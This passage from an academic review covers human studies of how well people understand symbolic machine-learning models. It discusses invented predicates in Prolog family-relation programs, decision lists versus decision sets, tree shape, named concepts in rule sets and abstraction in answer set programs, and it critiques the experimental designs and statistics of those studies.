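Finally, researchers often remove participants who seem lost or careless, which changes the population being measured. S. Schmid and colleagues excluded six students who had answered "don't know" to more than half of the questions, but equally confused students who guessed stayed in. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who did well enough on practice questions, so their scores apply to people who can already do the task reasonably well. The exclusions were reasonable because many people were rushing through for the payment, but the researchers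 acknowledge that excluding them may have raised the accuracy rates.

### Ceilings, order and comparisons

If nearly everyone gets nearly everything right, a test cannot show which of two programs is easier or which of two groups understands more. In Piltaver and colleagues' classification task, data-mining experts got 99% of the questions right and students about 97%, and the researchers attributed the few errors to random slips. However, the experts got 96% and the students 83% on the questions about changing an animal's class, and 89% and 64% on the discovery questions. Testing only classification would have suggested that the two groups read trees almost equally well.

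Testers can avoid a ceiling by asking harder questions or choosing less experienced readers. The Imperial College students would have been a poor choice for the main family experiment because most of them got everything right. Prior knowledge can also cause a ceiling, so Ai and colleagues disguised noughts and crosses as an "Island Game". Many people already play the original perfectly and would have had no room to improve.

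Order matters because people get quicker with practice and then tire. In the family experiment, everyone saw the programs in the same order, with the recursive ancestor program last. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue or lost motivation may have contributed to its low scores. The usual remedy is a Latin square, a set of orders in which every item appears equally often in every position. For four programs, the orders could be ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Practice and fatigue then affect each program's average about equally. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, planned to order the questions within each task this way, and to start each task with a test question from another domain.

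Answering one question can also help people answer another. About a third of the Imperial students made notes on their sheets, and some of the notes show that students named the predicates before answering, although nobody had asked them to yet. Participants in the main experiment were therefore asked for the name first in half the conditions and last in the other half. Muggleton and colleagues point out that, conversely, working through the cases may help people recognise the concept.

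A tester also has to decide whether to compare results within each person or between people. Piltaver and colleagues had each respondent work with many trees and compared results within each person, because people differ so much in speed and skill. This needs fewer participants, but it fails if seeing one version reveals the answer to another. Someone who has worked out that a program means "great-grandparent" already knows what a longer version of it means. Schmid and colleagues compromised by giving each student two programs with an invented predicate and two without. Different students still read the two versions of any one program, so differences between students could affect that comparison.

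### What answer time can stand for

Schmid and colleagues suggested that a long inspection time might be a sign of incomprehension, since time is easier to measure than understanding. However, they recorded the total time from when a participant first saw a problem until they had answered all seven questions. This total includes both studying the program and answering, so it cannot show whether a participant was slow to start or slow on each case. It correlated with the score at −0.38, which means that time accounts for about 14% of the variation in scores, far too little for it to replace the questions.

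Response times are ambiguous, because a fast reader may have understood at once or given up, and a slow one may be lost or just careful. Lage and colleagues therefore counted only the times of correct answers, and they told participants to put accuracy before speed. None of their changes to the rules had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but several affected time. With the rules in view and no deadline, people could apparently keep their accuracy up by working longer, so time is a reasonable measure of effort in such a test. But counting only correct answers can make the hardest questions look easier than they are, because the average time for those questions may come from the best readers alone.

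Times from different tasks are even harder to compare. In the tree survey, questions about changing an animal's class took longer partly because they required more mouse clicks. In the study of group recommendations, questions about changed inputs took nearly two minutes on average, compared with about one for simulation questions, probably because people had to run the model in their heads several times. Such differences reflect how much work a question requires at least as much as how well the reader understands the model.

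### Applying rules without understanding them

C(S,P) does not require a reader to know what a program is about. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) argues that someone can replicate a transparent process without understanding it. It cites the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. It also distinguishes a functional mental model, such as knowing that a switch turns on a lamp, from a structural one, such as knowing that the switch closes a circuit. Someone with the structural model can apply it to other circuits.

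The heatmap study gives the objection some support. Of the 23 people with accurate heatmaps who predicted at least 80% of the decisions, 12 could state the rule behind them (one class had a local peak and the other a valley). Nine described a wrong rule and two described none. Baer and colleagues caution that a pattern in a curve is hard to put into words, so some of these 11 may have known more than they could write. People given a written program can trace it mechanically, so they may need even less insight to do well.

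One reply is that understanding consists of several abilities, including prediction. Speith and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, list six: recognising what an output means, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting it, intervening to change it, explaining it and designing such a system. They accept that people can learn to predict a system from its inputs and outputs alone, without knowing how it works. On this view, a high classification score is good evidence that someone can predict the system, but a tester who wants evidence of another ability has to test it separately.

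Some of the harder-looking tasks don't help much with this. A reader can find which facts to delete from the aunt-and-uncle program by removing each of the five in turn and retracing the rules. Even a description can be a mechanical readout, such as "X is `q` of Z and Z is a parent of Y", which is why the sample question forbids it. The general statement is better, because no number of traced cases can prove that `p(X,Y)` is never true when X has no listed parent. The reader has to see that `q` needs a listed parent. To name `q`, the reader must similarly work out the concept from the conditions, although the word `parent` is a strong hint. The transfer question is probably the best of the eight if the tester takes the program away first, because memorised answers about Cara and Dan don't help and the reader isn't told to replace `parent` with `supervises`.

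Failure on these tasks is weaker evidence than success, since a person who understands may still lack the words or miss the analogy. The objection hardly matters for a nurse who only has to follow a chart correctly.

A test of a program also can't fairly demand knowledge that the program doesn't contain, such as the reason behind MYCIN's tetracycline rule.

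## Do invented predicates make programs easier to understand?

An invented predicate can make a program much shorter, but the reader has to work out what it means. In the grandparent program, the reader has to discover that `p1` means "parent" and then apply it twice. Without `p1`, the reader needs only the words `father` and `mother`, but has to check four combinations of them. In 2016 Schmid and colleagues ran an experiment to find out which version is easier to understand.

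### How many symbols an invented predicate saves

They measured the length of a program by its textual complexity, which is the number of times that predicate symbols, function symbols and variables occur in it. The family programs have no function symbols, so an expression such as `father(X,Z)` always counts as three, for one predicate symbol and two variables. The great-grandparent program with the invented predicate comes to 24:

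```
p(X,Y)  :- p1(X,U), p1(U,Z), p1(Z,Y).    4 x 3 = 12
p1(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).                  2 x 3 =  6
p1(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).                  2 x 3 =  6
```

Without `p1`, the program needs a separate rule for each of the eight possible sequences of fathers and mothers. Each rule has 12 symbols, so the total is 96.

Without `p1`, a relation that spans k generations needs 2^k rules, which total 3(k + 1)2^k symbols. With `p1`, it needs only 3(k + 1) + 12 symbols. The totals are 36 and 21 for grandparents, and would be 240 and 27 for great-great-grandparents. But an invented predicate does not always make a program shorter. The grandfather program has 18 symbols without `p1` and 21 with it, because defining `p1` takes 12 symbols and the program uses it only once. The recursive ancestor program shrinks from 30 symbols to 27.

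Textual complexity weights every symbol equally, so it probably overstates the effort of reading the 96-symbol program. The program's eight rules all have the same shape, and a reader who notices this after three or four can skim the rest.

### The pilot and the main experiment

Schmid and colleagues first tried their questions in March 2016 on 16 computer science students at Imperial College London. The students worked on paper and took about 20 minutes to answer questions about the four programs. They got nearly everything right, and most named every program correctly, whether or not the rules contained familiar words. The researchers suspected that some students had named the predicates before answering because doing so made the questions easier, and decided to test this.

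The main experiment took place a month later, online and during class, with 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück. All had passed a one-semester Prolog course, so they had some experience, but less than the London students. They practised on a program for "sibling" and then worked through grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, always in that order. For each program they answered seven questions and suggested a meaningful name for `p`, and for `p1` if the program contained it.

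The researchers varied three things. Some students saw public names, with `father` and `mother` in the rules and a family tree with names like Jake and Matilda. The others saw private names, with `q1` and `q2` in place of `father` and `mother`, and an abstract tree. Each student got `p1` in two of the four programs, either the first and third or the second and fourth. Some students had to name each program before answering the questions about it, and the others had to name it afterwards. This 2×2×2 design divided the 78 students into eight groups of about ten.

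The table shows the results next to the symbol counts. Each mean score averages the published scores of three groups of students, those who gave a correct name, a wrong name or no name, weighted by group size.

| Program | Symbols without `p1` | Symbols with `p1` | Mean score (of 7) | Students who named it correctly (of 78) | Their score | Score with a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 5.7 | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
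| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 5.9 | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 6.2 | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 4.2 | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Great-grandparent had the highest score. If length made programs hard, it should have had the lowest, at least among the half of the class who read all eight rules. Practice may partly explain the high score, because the first three programs came in order of length and are similar, so a student who had worked out grandparents had little left to discover about great-grandparents. But practice cannot explain why scores then fell by two questions on a program with about 30 symbols.

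### Why the recursive program was harder

In the ancestor program, the first rule for `p` covers parents, and the second is recursive: X is `p` of Y if X is a parent of someone who is `p` of Y. Suppose the question is whether `p(jake,bob)` is true. Jake is not Bob's parent, so the first rule fails and the reader turns to the second. Jake has two children, Alice and John, and the reader has to pick one to start with:

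```
p(jake,bob)?
    try John:   p(john,bob)?    his children and grandchildren
                                do not include Bob: go back
    try Alice:  p(alice,bob)?   her children are Ted and Megan
        try Ted:    p(ted,bob)?     Ted is Bob's father: true
```

At each step, the reader replaces one question about `p` with another question about `p`, and has to remember which alternatives remain.

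The length of the chain probably didn't make the program difficult. No chain of parents in this family tree has more than three links, so the ancestor questions never required a longer chain than the great-grandparent questions, which students had just handled well. But the great-grandparent rule lists all three links, so the reader can see where to stop. The second ancestor rule defines `p` in terms of itself, and a reader who doesn't yet know what `p` means may not see how that explains anything.

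*Like a Nesting Doll* (2024) calls recursion a "threshold concept", one that students find hard to grasp but that opens up new ways of thinking once they do. The first-year engineering course it studied, at the University of Auckland, introduces recursion only in week 11 of 12. One student there had complained that the visual representation of recursion and memory was hard to understand.

Eye tracking also offers some evidence on where readers get stuck. In *Comprehending Python Repetition Structures*, da Costa, da Costa and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 undergraduates as they worked out what short Python programs would output. Two tasks, adding the numbers from one to n and raising a number to a power, were written either as a recursive function or as a loop. Readers of the recursive versions made about 50% more backward eye movements, mostly between the line that ends the recursion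 and the line that calls the function again. The difference was not statistically significant on its own, but the pattern is what we would expect if readers were trying to keep their place in a chain of calls.

The experiment with family relations gives weaker evidence about recursion than the drop in scores suggests, because the ancestor program always came last. Schmid and colleagues planned a follow-up with the programs in different orders. The scores of students who named the ancestor program correctly suggest that tiredness or lost motivation played a part. Students who realise that `p` means "ancestor" can answer from the family tree without working through the recursion, so they should do about as well as on the other programs. Yet the 32 students who named it correctly got only 5.75 questions right on average, nearly one fewer than those who named the other programs correctly. Some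 may have recognised the relation only after answering, and others may have become careless. Still, scores had been rising until then, and students were getting faster, so it would be surprising if tiredness explained most of the drop.

### Whether the invented predicate helped

The researchers expected `p1` to help wherever it makes a program shorter, and most of all with great-grandparents, where it removes three quarters of the symbols. They found such an effect in only one condition. Among students who had private names and had to name the program last, those whose great-grandparent program contained `p1` answered about 1.6 more questions correctly than those given the eight long rules. The p-value was 0.09, so a difference at least this large would occur about 9% of the time if `p1` had no effect. That is above the usual 5% threshold, and the comparison involves only about ten students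 on each side. Schmid and colleagues call their hypothesis "partially" confirmed, but this evidence for it is weak.

Their explanation is reasonable. Students in this condition had neither familiar words nor a prompt to think about the meaning, so they had the most to gain from a shorter program. In the other conditions, many students were probably close to full marks, so the test could hardly have detected an improvement. The London students, who answered almost everything correctly in all conditions, did not benefit from invented predicates or public names. The researchers suggest that complete novices might show larger or different effects.

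A ceiling effect could hide a real benefit, but it is not evidence of one. Fürnkranz and colleagues are sympathetic to the idea that structure makes rules easier to understand, but they also conclude that more work is needed to establish whether compression is the reason.

### Why naming a program is not the same as understanding it

The clearest result is that students who gave `p` a correct name answered more questions correctly than those who gave it a wrong one. The difference was between 1 and 2.7 questions on each of the four programs, and always highly significant. Schmid and colleagues had predicted this because they think people understand an unfamiliar predicate by matching it to a concept they already have. They summarise the finding as "Comprehensibility means to be able to give a meaningful name to a program."

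The result does not show that finding the right name helps people answer, because the researchers did not control who found it. The students who did may have been better at Prolog or have tried harder. Muggleton and colleagues, who reprinted the experiment in 2018, also acknowledge that working through the questions may help people recognise the predicate. The published scores combine students who named the program before answering the questions with students who named it afterwards, and a name could have helped the second group only if they had thought of it before being asked.

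A single misreading can also produce both a wrong name and wrong answers. Some students called the grandparent program "grandfather" or "grandson". Anyone who overlooks the rules or conditions that involve mothers will choose a name like that and will also wrongly reject grandmothers in the questions. Other students were misled by the particular tree they saw; one described a grandparent as a "parent of parent with 2 children". For the ancestor program, wrong names tended to be too broad, like "related".

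The order of naming is better evidence about cause because the researchers controlled it. If thinking of a name helps people understand a program, students who had to name it first should have scored higher. In general they did not, which surprised the researchers, who had expected a name to spare people some of the work of running the program in their heads. Names may still help. Students told to name the program may not have found the right name, and students in the other group may have named it silently, as some of the London students had done on paper. A stronger test would give the correct name to a random half of the readers.

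People can also use a program fairly well without being able to name it. The 18 students who gave great-grandparent a wrong name still answered an average of 5.78 of the seven questions correctly (83%), compared with about three expected from guessing. With private names, one student described the grandparent relation as "X and Y are connected via an internode". This isn't the usual name, but it fits the program's first rule exactly, and someone who thinks of the relation this way could answer every question.

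The researchers' two hypotheses about time received mixed support. Students who took longer over a program tended to score lower, but the relationship was weak. Students gave correct names faster than wrong ones on every program except ancestor, but the difference was significant only for the grandfather program without `p1`. Schmid and colleagues suggest that if a user takes a long time to name a predicate, a learning system could offer examples, for instance by highlighting pairs of ancestors and descendants in the tree. However, when the ancestor program contained `p1`, students who gave no name spent significantly less time on the naming question than those who named it correctly. They had presumably given up, and a system that waited for a long pause would not have offered them help.

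### The disagreement over familiar names

Researchers have described the experiment's results on familiar names differently. Schmid and colleagues conclude that public names make programs easier to understand, and Muggleton and colleagues repeat this in 2018 without the supporting figures. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite the same experiment for a disappointing result. They think it natural that a structured program is easier to understand if its intermediate concepts mean something to the reader, but find it interesting that public names did not consistently shorten answer times.

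The results in the 2017 paper give each side only partial support. Average scores were higher with public names for all four programs, but the difference was significant only for grandfather (1.55 questions, p = 0.03). It was marginal for great-grandparent (1.12 questions, p = 0.069), and the paper reports no significant difference for the other two. One heading in the paper mentions effects on both score and time, but the paragraph under it covers only score. Fürnkranz and colleagues are therefore right that the paper shows no gain in speed, but without figures for time, readers cannot tell whether the names made a small difference to speed or none.

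Even the significant result for grandfather is less solid than it looks. The benefit of public names depended strongly on whether the program contained `p1` (interaction −2.52, p = 0.017). Judging by how the paper reports its other effects, the 1.55 applies to students who had `p1`. For those without it, the estimate would be 1.55 − 2.52, or about one question fewer with public names. It is hard to see why the words `father` and `mother` would help readers of one version and hinder readers of the other.

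One possible reason is that the printed grandfather program with `p1` mistakenly covers some grandmothers too. If the answer key assumed "grandfather", students who traced `q1` and `q2` correctly would have lost points, while those who guessed from the word `father` would have gained them. This would also help explain why only 28 students named this program correctly, fewer than for any other, including the recursive one. Chance is another possible reason. If the researchers tested the three factors and all their combinations, they ran seven tests per program, or 28 in total. Even if nothing had any effect, we would expect one or two of these tests to give p-values below 0.05, and the paper reports two.

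Fürnkranz and colleagues also misdescribe the experiment when they say that "all predicates had meaningful names" in the public version. The predicates `p` and `p1` kept their placeholder names in both versions. Only `father` and `mother`, which come from the background knowledge, had their names changed. No participant saw a rule that used the word `parent`. The results therefore cannot show whether a good name for an invented predicate helps, which is what Fürnkranz and colleagues wanted to know.

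The private names did not hide the family setting very well either. Most students who saw `q1` and `q2` still described the programs as family relations, perhaps because the abstract tree looks like a family tree. If so, the two groups were reading much the same thing, and the experiment may underestimate how much familiar words help readers who have no other clue.

### What happens when the intermediate steps have good names

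Ordinary programming offers a closer test of naming. In *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?*, Cates, Yunik and Feitelson (2021) showed 113 people, most with at least three years of work experience as programmers, six short mathematical functions in Python. Every function was called `foo`, and participants had to give it a better name. Each function came in three versions. For variance, one version did the whole calculation in a single expression, another first stored the length of the list and its average as `tmp1` and `tmp2`, and the third called them `n` and `mean`. Like an invented predicate, an intermediate variable splits a long definition into parts that the reader can take in separately. Each participant saw one randomly chosen version of each function, so a difference in success can be attributed to the version.

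For the function that tests whether a triangle has a right angle, 31% of the names participants gave the single-expression version were correct, compared with 73% for the version with meaningful variable names. Placeholders alone produced part of this improvement. For two other functions, which test whether lines are parallel and add up an arithmetic series, placeholders seem to have slightly reduced accuracy, while meaningful names slightly increased it. The remaining three functions showed no large differences. Only the improvement for the right-angle function remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, although accuracy was also higher with meaningful names across all six functions combined (p = 0.002).

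The right-angle function was also the hardest, and good names generally helped more with harder functions. This fits the ceiling effect in the family experiment, where most students could name `p` and `p1` themselves and had little need for supplied names. Cates and colleagues conclude that breaking an expression into parts helps little unless the parts have names that raise the level of abstraction.

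That may be right, but their test favours good names, because a name such as `mean` hints at the answer "variance" even to someone who hasn't followed the code. The hint would have helped less if participants had been asked to calculate what `foo` returns for a new list. The results also rest on about 33 answers per version of each function, and participants could skip questions they found difficult.

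### Concepts without an everyday name

All the evidence so far concerns concepts that readers already have. The Osnabrück students knew what a parent is, and had only to recognise it behind `p1`. A learning system has no reason to restrict itself to concepts with everyday names, and inventing unfamiliar ones is arguably the most interesting thing it could do. Fürnkranz and colleagues give an example that shows the difficulty. The task is to decide whether an even number of five inputs, x1 to x5, are true. A flat program needs 16 rules with five conditions each, one rule for every acceptable combination. Three invented predicates reduce this to eight rules:

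```
inv1 :- x4, x5.          inv1 :- not x4, not x5.
inv2 :- x3, not inv1.    inv2 :- not x3, inv1.
inv3 :- x2, not inv2.    inv3 :- not x2, inv2.
p    :- x1, not inv3.    p    :- not x1, inv3.
```

The flat program has 96 predicate symbols and the structured one has 24, with no variables to count in either. The totals were the same for great-grandparents, where the reduction brought at most a marginal benefit. Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that the structured version is much easier to comprehend, but note that they know of no psychological work that supports this. However, they print it with the names `parity45`, `parity345` and `parity2345`, which reveal the idea to anyone who knows that parity means being odd or even. With `inv1`, `inv2` and `inv3`, as a system might print it, the reader has to discover that `inv2` means "an even number of x3, x4 and x5 are true", a concept that has no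 everyday word.

People might well find the structured program worse than the flat one for classifying cases but better for explaining the concept, so an experiment would have to test both. To classify a case with the flat program, they only need to find a rule that matches all five inputs, which is tedious but not very difficult. With the structured program, they have to work through four steps, most of which contain a "not". But someone who understands how each predicate builds on the last can state the general idea and extend it to six inputs without remembering the rules.

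Some measures from the family experiment do not apply to such concepts. Predicate recognition requires a correct public name, and `inv2` has none. A tester could instead ask readers to describe `inv2` in their own words or to decide when it is true. The hypothesis that people understand a new predicate by matching it to one they know would also need revising, because here they would have to learn the concept from its definition.

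Somebody can of course make up a name. One method that Gentili and colleagues describe infers hidden relations from a database, and in a collection of facts about films it found a relation that connects a film's genre with its language. The suggested name was `genre_lang`, which tells the reader what the relation connects but not how. Another system learned rules about which professor advises which student, and invented this predicate (leaving out its probability):

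```
r_1_1(A,B,C) :- publication(P,A,C), publication(P,B,C).
```

The invented predicate `r_1_1` holds if A and B co-authored a publication from project C. Gentili and colleagues propose calling it "collaborated on", which is easy to understand but broader than the definition. A student and a professor who spent a year on a project together without publishing anything have collaborated in the ordinary sense, yet `r_1_1` is false for them. A reader who trusts the name would get this case wrong, while one who had only the placeholder would have to read the definition and would probably get it right. Cates and colleagues cite a similar result for programmers, an experiment by Avidan and Feitelson in which misleading variable names were worse for comprehension than single letters.

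People who judge names do not always notice such mismatches. In a study by Gentili and colleagues, 14 people scored proposed names, and the correct name received the highest total for every family predicate. But for one of these predicates, four people gave full marks to the wrong name "ancestor" and another four gave it half marks, even though they could see the rules and the relations were familiar. They did not have to apply the rules, so the study cannot show whether a better name would have led to better answers. In a trial reported in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025), language models supplied intuitive names for learned predicates as part of longer explanations. People who read these explanations did no better than people who learned on their own, but the trial compared whole explanations, so it cannot isolate the effect of the names.

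A direct test would give each randomly chosen reader one of three versions of the same learned program: one with no invented predicate, one where the predicate has a placeholder name, or one where it has a proposed name. All readers would then classify the same new cases. In some of these cases, such as the student and professor who never published, the name's everyday meaning and the predicate's definition should give different answers. Otherwise, a reader could classify every case correctly by relying on the name and ignoring the rules.

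## How length, grouping and format change understanding

Students scored highest on great-grandparent, the longest of the family programs when written without `p1`. This gives some reason to doubt that shorter models are easier to understand, as people who build rules and decision trees often assume. But the programs defined different relations, so the scores do not isolate the effect of length. Testing that effect requires changing the length of an explanation while keeping its content the same.

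### Changing the form but not the content

One way is to write the same model in two forms, check that they give the same output for every possible case, and give each form to a randomly chosen half of the readers. Here is a made-up model for sorting patients, first as a decision list:

```
if fever and cough    then flu
else if rash          then measles
else if tired         then anaemia
```

And here it is as a decision set:

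```
if fever and cough                                then flu
if rash and not (fever and cough)                 then measles
if tired and not rash and not (fever and cough)   then anaemia
```

In the list, every "else" means "and none of the rules above applied". The rules in the set have no order, and each includes all its conditions. Both versions give the same result for every patient, but the list mentions four conditions and the set nine. The list is probably easier to use for diagnosing one patient. To describe who counts as anaemic, a reader of the set can copy out the last rule, while a reader of the list has to work out what the earlier rules exclude.

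Even this pair differs in both order and length, and many published comparisons change much more at once. For example, *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, a study of how to explain the risks of radiotherapy for breast cancer, compared raw rules with a radar chart and a list of weighted factors. The chart and the list also weighted and grouped the information, so if people prefer the chart to the raw rules, the reason could be the grouping or the picture. The researchers reasonably wanted to evaluate the whole system, but a designer cannot tell from such a test which part to keep.

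### Tables, trees and rules

Huysmans and colleagues compared four formats for credit-scoring models, including decision tables, trees and if-then rules, in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). Business students who had never used any of the formats classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers measured accuracy, response time and confidence. The students were more accurate with decision tables and preferred them.

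In these tables, each case matches exactly one entry, so the reader has no path to trace and no rules to combine. That advantage may not last as models grow, because a full table for three yes-or-no conditions has eight entries and one for ten has 1,024, although merging entries can shorten it. The subject may also matter, as Lage and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Subramanian and colleagues in which people preferred trees to tables for games.

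Also in 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked students to compare pairs of models produced by three tree-learning and three rule-learning algorithms. (Piltaver and colleagues report 50 students, Fürnkranz and colleagues 100.) The students found trees more understandable than rules, but they judged the models without having to use them. Piltaver and colleagues report that more complex models seemed less understandable in the study, while Lage and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger models can be more interpretable. Both may be right, since the students' preference reportedly depended on the subject.

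The professionals who took part in *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* preferred decision trees to two other kinds of explanation, but the study did not establish whether trees improved their understanding.

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec compared decision sets with decision lists in 2016. They recruited 47 students from a data-mining course at Stanford and showed each either a set or a list. Algorithms had learned both models from about 150,000 medical records to predict diseases such as asthma, depression and lung cancer. The students answered ten true-or-false questions, such as whether one can be absolutely sure that a smoker with a respiratory illness has lung cancer. They also wrote two descriptions of the patients who have a particular disease.

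| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false answers correct | 97% | 82% |
| Seconds per true-or-false answer | 28 | 36 |
| Descriptions correct | 81% | 17% |
| Seconds per correct description | 113 | 397 |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |

Many readers of the list forgot that a rule applies only to patients whom no earlier rule covered. The anaemia rule illustrates this difficulty, which is much more serious when describing a disease than when judging a single patient.

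People did far worse with the list, even though it probably had less than half as much to read. The set had 12 rules with an average of 3.17 conditions, or 38 in all. The list had 11 rules with an average of 8.46 conditions, but the researchers counted the conditions of all earlier rules toward each rule's total. If the list's conditions were evenly spread, it had about 1.4 per rule, or 16 in all.

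The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because the set and the list came from different algorithms and were not two versions of one model. The list left out two rare blood cancers. The markers also counted mentioning another disease in a description as a mistake, although a list defines each disease partly by excluding those above it. The figure of 397 seconds is based on fewer than ten correct descriptions, since only about 23 students saw the list.

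### The shape of a tree

Piltaver and colleagues used one format and changed one property of the tree at a time. Their survey had 98 questions. Fifty-two people answered all of them, and another 17 answered only the classification questions. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves, the end points that give a class. The researchers made trees with three-way splits by merging pairs of yes-or-no attributes. For instance, "aquatic" and "breathes" became one attribute with the values "aquatic and breathes", "aquatic and does not breathe" and "terrestrial". The new tree had much the same structure and sorted the same animals.

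In tests by Piltaver and colleagues, the property that mattered most was question depth, which is how far down the tree the reader had to go to answer the question. In 18 comparisons of classification questions that differed only in depth, people took significantly longer on the deeper question in 13 and rated it significantly harder in 16. Accuracy did not change, because almost everyone got these questions right. The number of leaves had a weaker effect, mainly on nontrivial questions. This makes sense, because a reader following one branch can ignore the others.

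Opinions about whole trees, by contrast, depended more on the number of leaves than on depth. People rated 11 trees for comprehensibility, and the average difficulty rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves but only 0.57 with depth. On average, people saw almost no difference between two trees with nine leaves each, even though one was twice as deep. Many respondents strongly preferred a tree with two-way splits to an equivalent one with three-way splits, and about as many strongly preferred the three-way version.

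People took longer to check statements containing "not" and made more errors on them than on positive ones. Negation had a larger effect than depth, number of leaves or branching. This is a disadvantage of the decision set for anaemia, which uses "not" where the list doesn't. People also strongly preferred a drawn tree to the same tree in plain text. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average preference for the drawing was 2.3, compared with 1.9 for a tree with four leaves over one with ten. But they had seen trees drawn in that style for most of the survey, so familiarity probably explains some of their preference for the drawing.

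### Longer rules, repeated terms and new concepts

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) at Harvard and Google ran the most systematic experiments on length. They wrote the rules by hand to control every feature, and recruited 600 people online to check recommendations for aliens. Participants saw a decision set describing one alien's tastes, some facts about the situation, and a suggested meal, then decided whether the meal agreed with the rules. In a parallel version, the rules matched symptoms with medicines. Participants had no prior knowledge of aliens' tastes to draw on, and each question was about a different alien.

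Lage and colleagues, from the same group, repeated the experiments with 900 new recruits and added two tasks. Participants had to choose a recommendation themselves, and to decide whether changing a fact would alter the verdict on a given recommendation. The rules stayed on the screen in both studies.

The researchers varied the number of lines (from 2 to 10), the number of items in each line's recommendation, and how often the same condition appeared in different lines. They also varied the number of new concepts and whether these had names. For example, a set could define "windy" on a separate line and then use the word:

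```
checking the news or coughing  ->  windy
weekend and windy              ->  fruit and grains
```

Or it could write the definition out where it was needed:

```
weekend and (checking the news or coughing)  ->  fruit and grains
```

The table shows how many extra seconds each change added to a correct answer, according to the regressions in the two papers.

| Change | Recipes, 2018 | Medicines, 2018 | Recipes, 2019 | Medicines, 2019 |
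|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in the recommendation | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the concepts on separate lines | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |

New concepts slowed people down much more than extra lines or repeated terms did in both studies and both settings. Repetition had a significant effect only for recipes in 2018. Lage and colleagues point out that designers of decision sets have worked to keep rules from overlapping, which reduces repetition, and suggest they focus more on length and new concepts. The exact figures are less dependable. An extra line added about three times as much time in 2018 as in 2019, so these numbers can't reliably predict how long a doctor will need for a ten-line rule set.

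Accuracy changed much less than response time, and in the 2019 study it did not change significantly. In the 2018 study, it fell significantly with length in the medicine version, but it rose with the number of new concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity may make people slow down and think more carefully. The instruction to put accuracy first also matters, because people made far more mistakes in pilot studies with a time limit. Under time pressure, explanations that otherwise only take longer to read could well lead to more errors.

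People mostly gave lower satisfaction ratings when questions took longer. In the 2018 study, each extra line lowered ratings by a little under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, for both recipes and medicines. A new concept lowered ratings by about as much for recipes but made almost no difference for medicines, even though it added nearly five seconds to people's response time there. Lage and colleagues add that online workers may dislike slow questions simply because they earn less per hour.

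### Why named concepts slowed people down

People were 8 to 15 seconds faster when the rules contained full definitions instead of named concepts, which work much like `p1` in the grandparent program. The researchers had expected the named concepts to save time.

One reason may be that the names saved very little text. Suppose a concept combines m conditions and the rules use it k times. Writing it out each time takes mk terms, while naming it takes m + k + 1: m for the definition, one for the new name and k for its uses. The name therefore shortens the text only if (m − 1)(k − 1) is greater than 2. In the 2019 experiment each named concept appeared just twice, so a name saved text only if the concept had at least four conditions. Readers also had to find the definition on one line and then look for the name on another.

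The choice of names may also have made the task harder. In the example above, an alien that coughs counts as "windy", which is unrelated to the word's usual meaning. And since every question introduced a new alien with new rules, people never had the chance to learn a concept and use it again. A nurse who uses the same definition of "high risk" every day does have that chance. The result is good evidence that naming a concept makes a model harder to use on first reading, but it doesn't show that this difficulty outweighs the benefit for someone who keeps using the model.

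### Leaving out details and grouping them

In the alien experiments, people could consult the rules while they answered. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested what people retain from explanations that they can no longer see. They used answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which the solutions of a program are called answer sets. This small program decides whether a flower has a scent:

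```
needsWater :- habitatWater.
needsWater :- habitatMud.
scent      :- spiky, needsWater, headLargerLeaf.
```

Suppose that there are only three flowers to classify. All have spiky leaves. One lives in water and has a head larger than its leaves, one lives in mud and has a smaller head, and one lives in sand and has a larger head. Spikiness doesn't help to tell them apart, so the program can do without it. The researchers call this removal. Water and mud both lead to the same conclusion, so a single condition can replace them, which the researchers call clustering. The result is shorter:

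```
needsWater :- habitatWaterOrMud.
scent      :- needsWater, headLargerLeaf.
```

The formal definition says when such a simplification is safe. Let P be the program, F the facts about one case, and m a mapping that deletes some statements or merges several into one. For every case in a given set, the following must hold, where AS stands for the answer sets:

```
m(AS(P and F)) = AS(m(P) and m(F))
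```

Solving the original program and then simplifying the answer must give the same result as simplifying the program first and then solving it. This guarantee covers only the cases in the set. For example, the original program classifies a fourth flower with smooth leaves, a watery habitat and a large head as unscented, but the simplified program classifies it as scented.

The experiment used flowers, mushrooms and cacti, each with six attributes. In the learning phase, participants saw two positive examples of each kind with an explanation. For one cactus, the full explanation was that it grows slowly because it is adaptive (it has many arms and is short), is not leaf-like in shape, and has flowers, a thick stem and few spines. Participants then classified six new specimens, three positive and three negative, without explanations, and stated how confident they were. They were randomly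 assigned to receive either full explanations (the default group) or explanations with clustering, removal or both.

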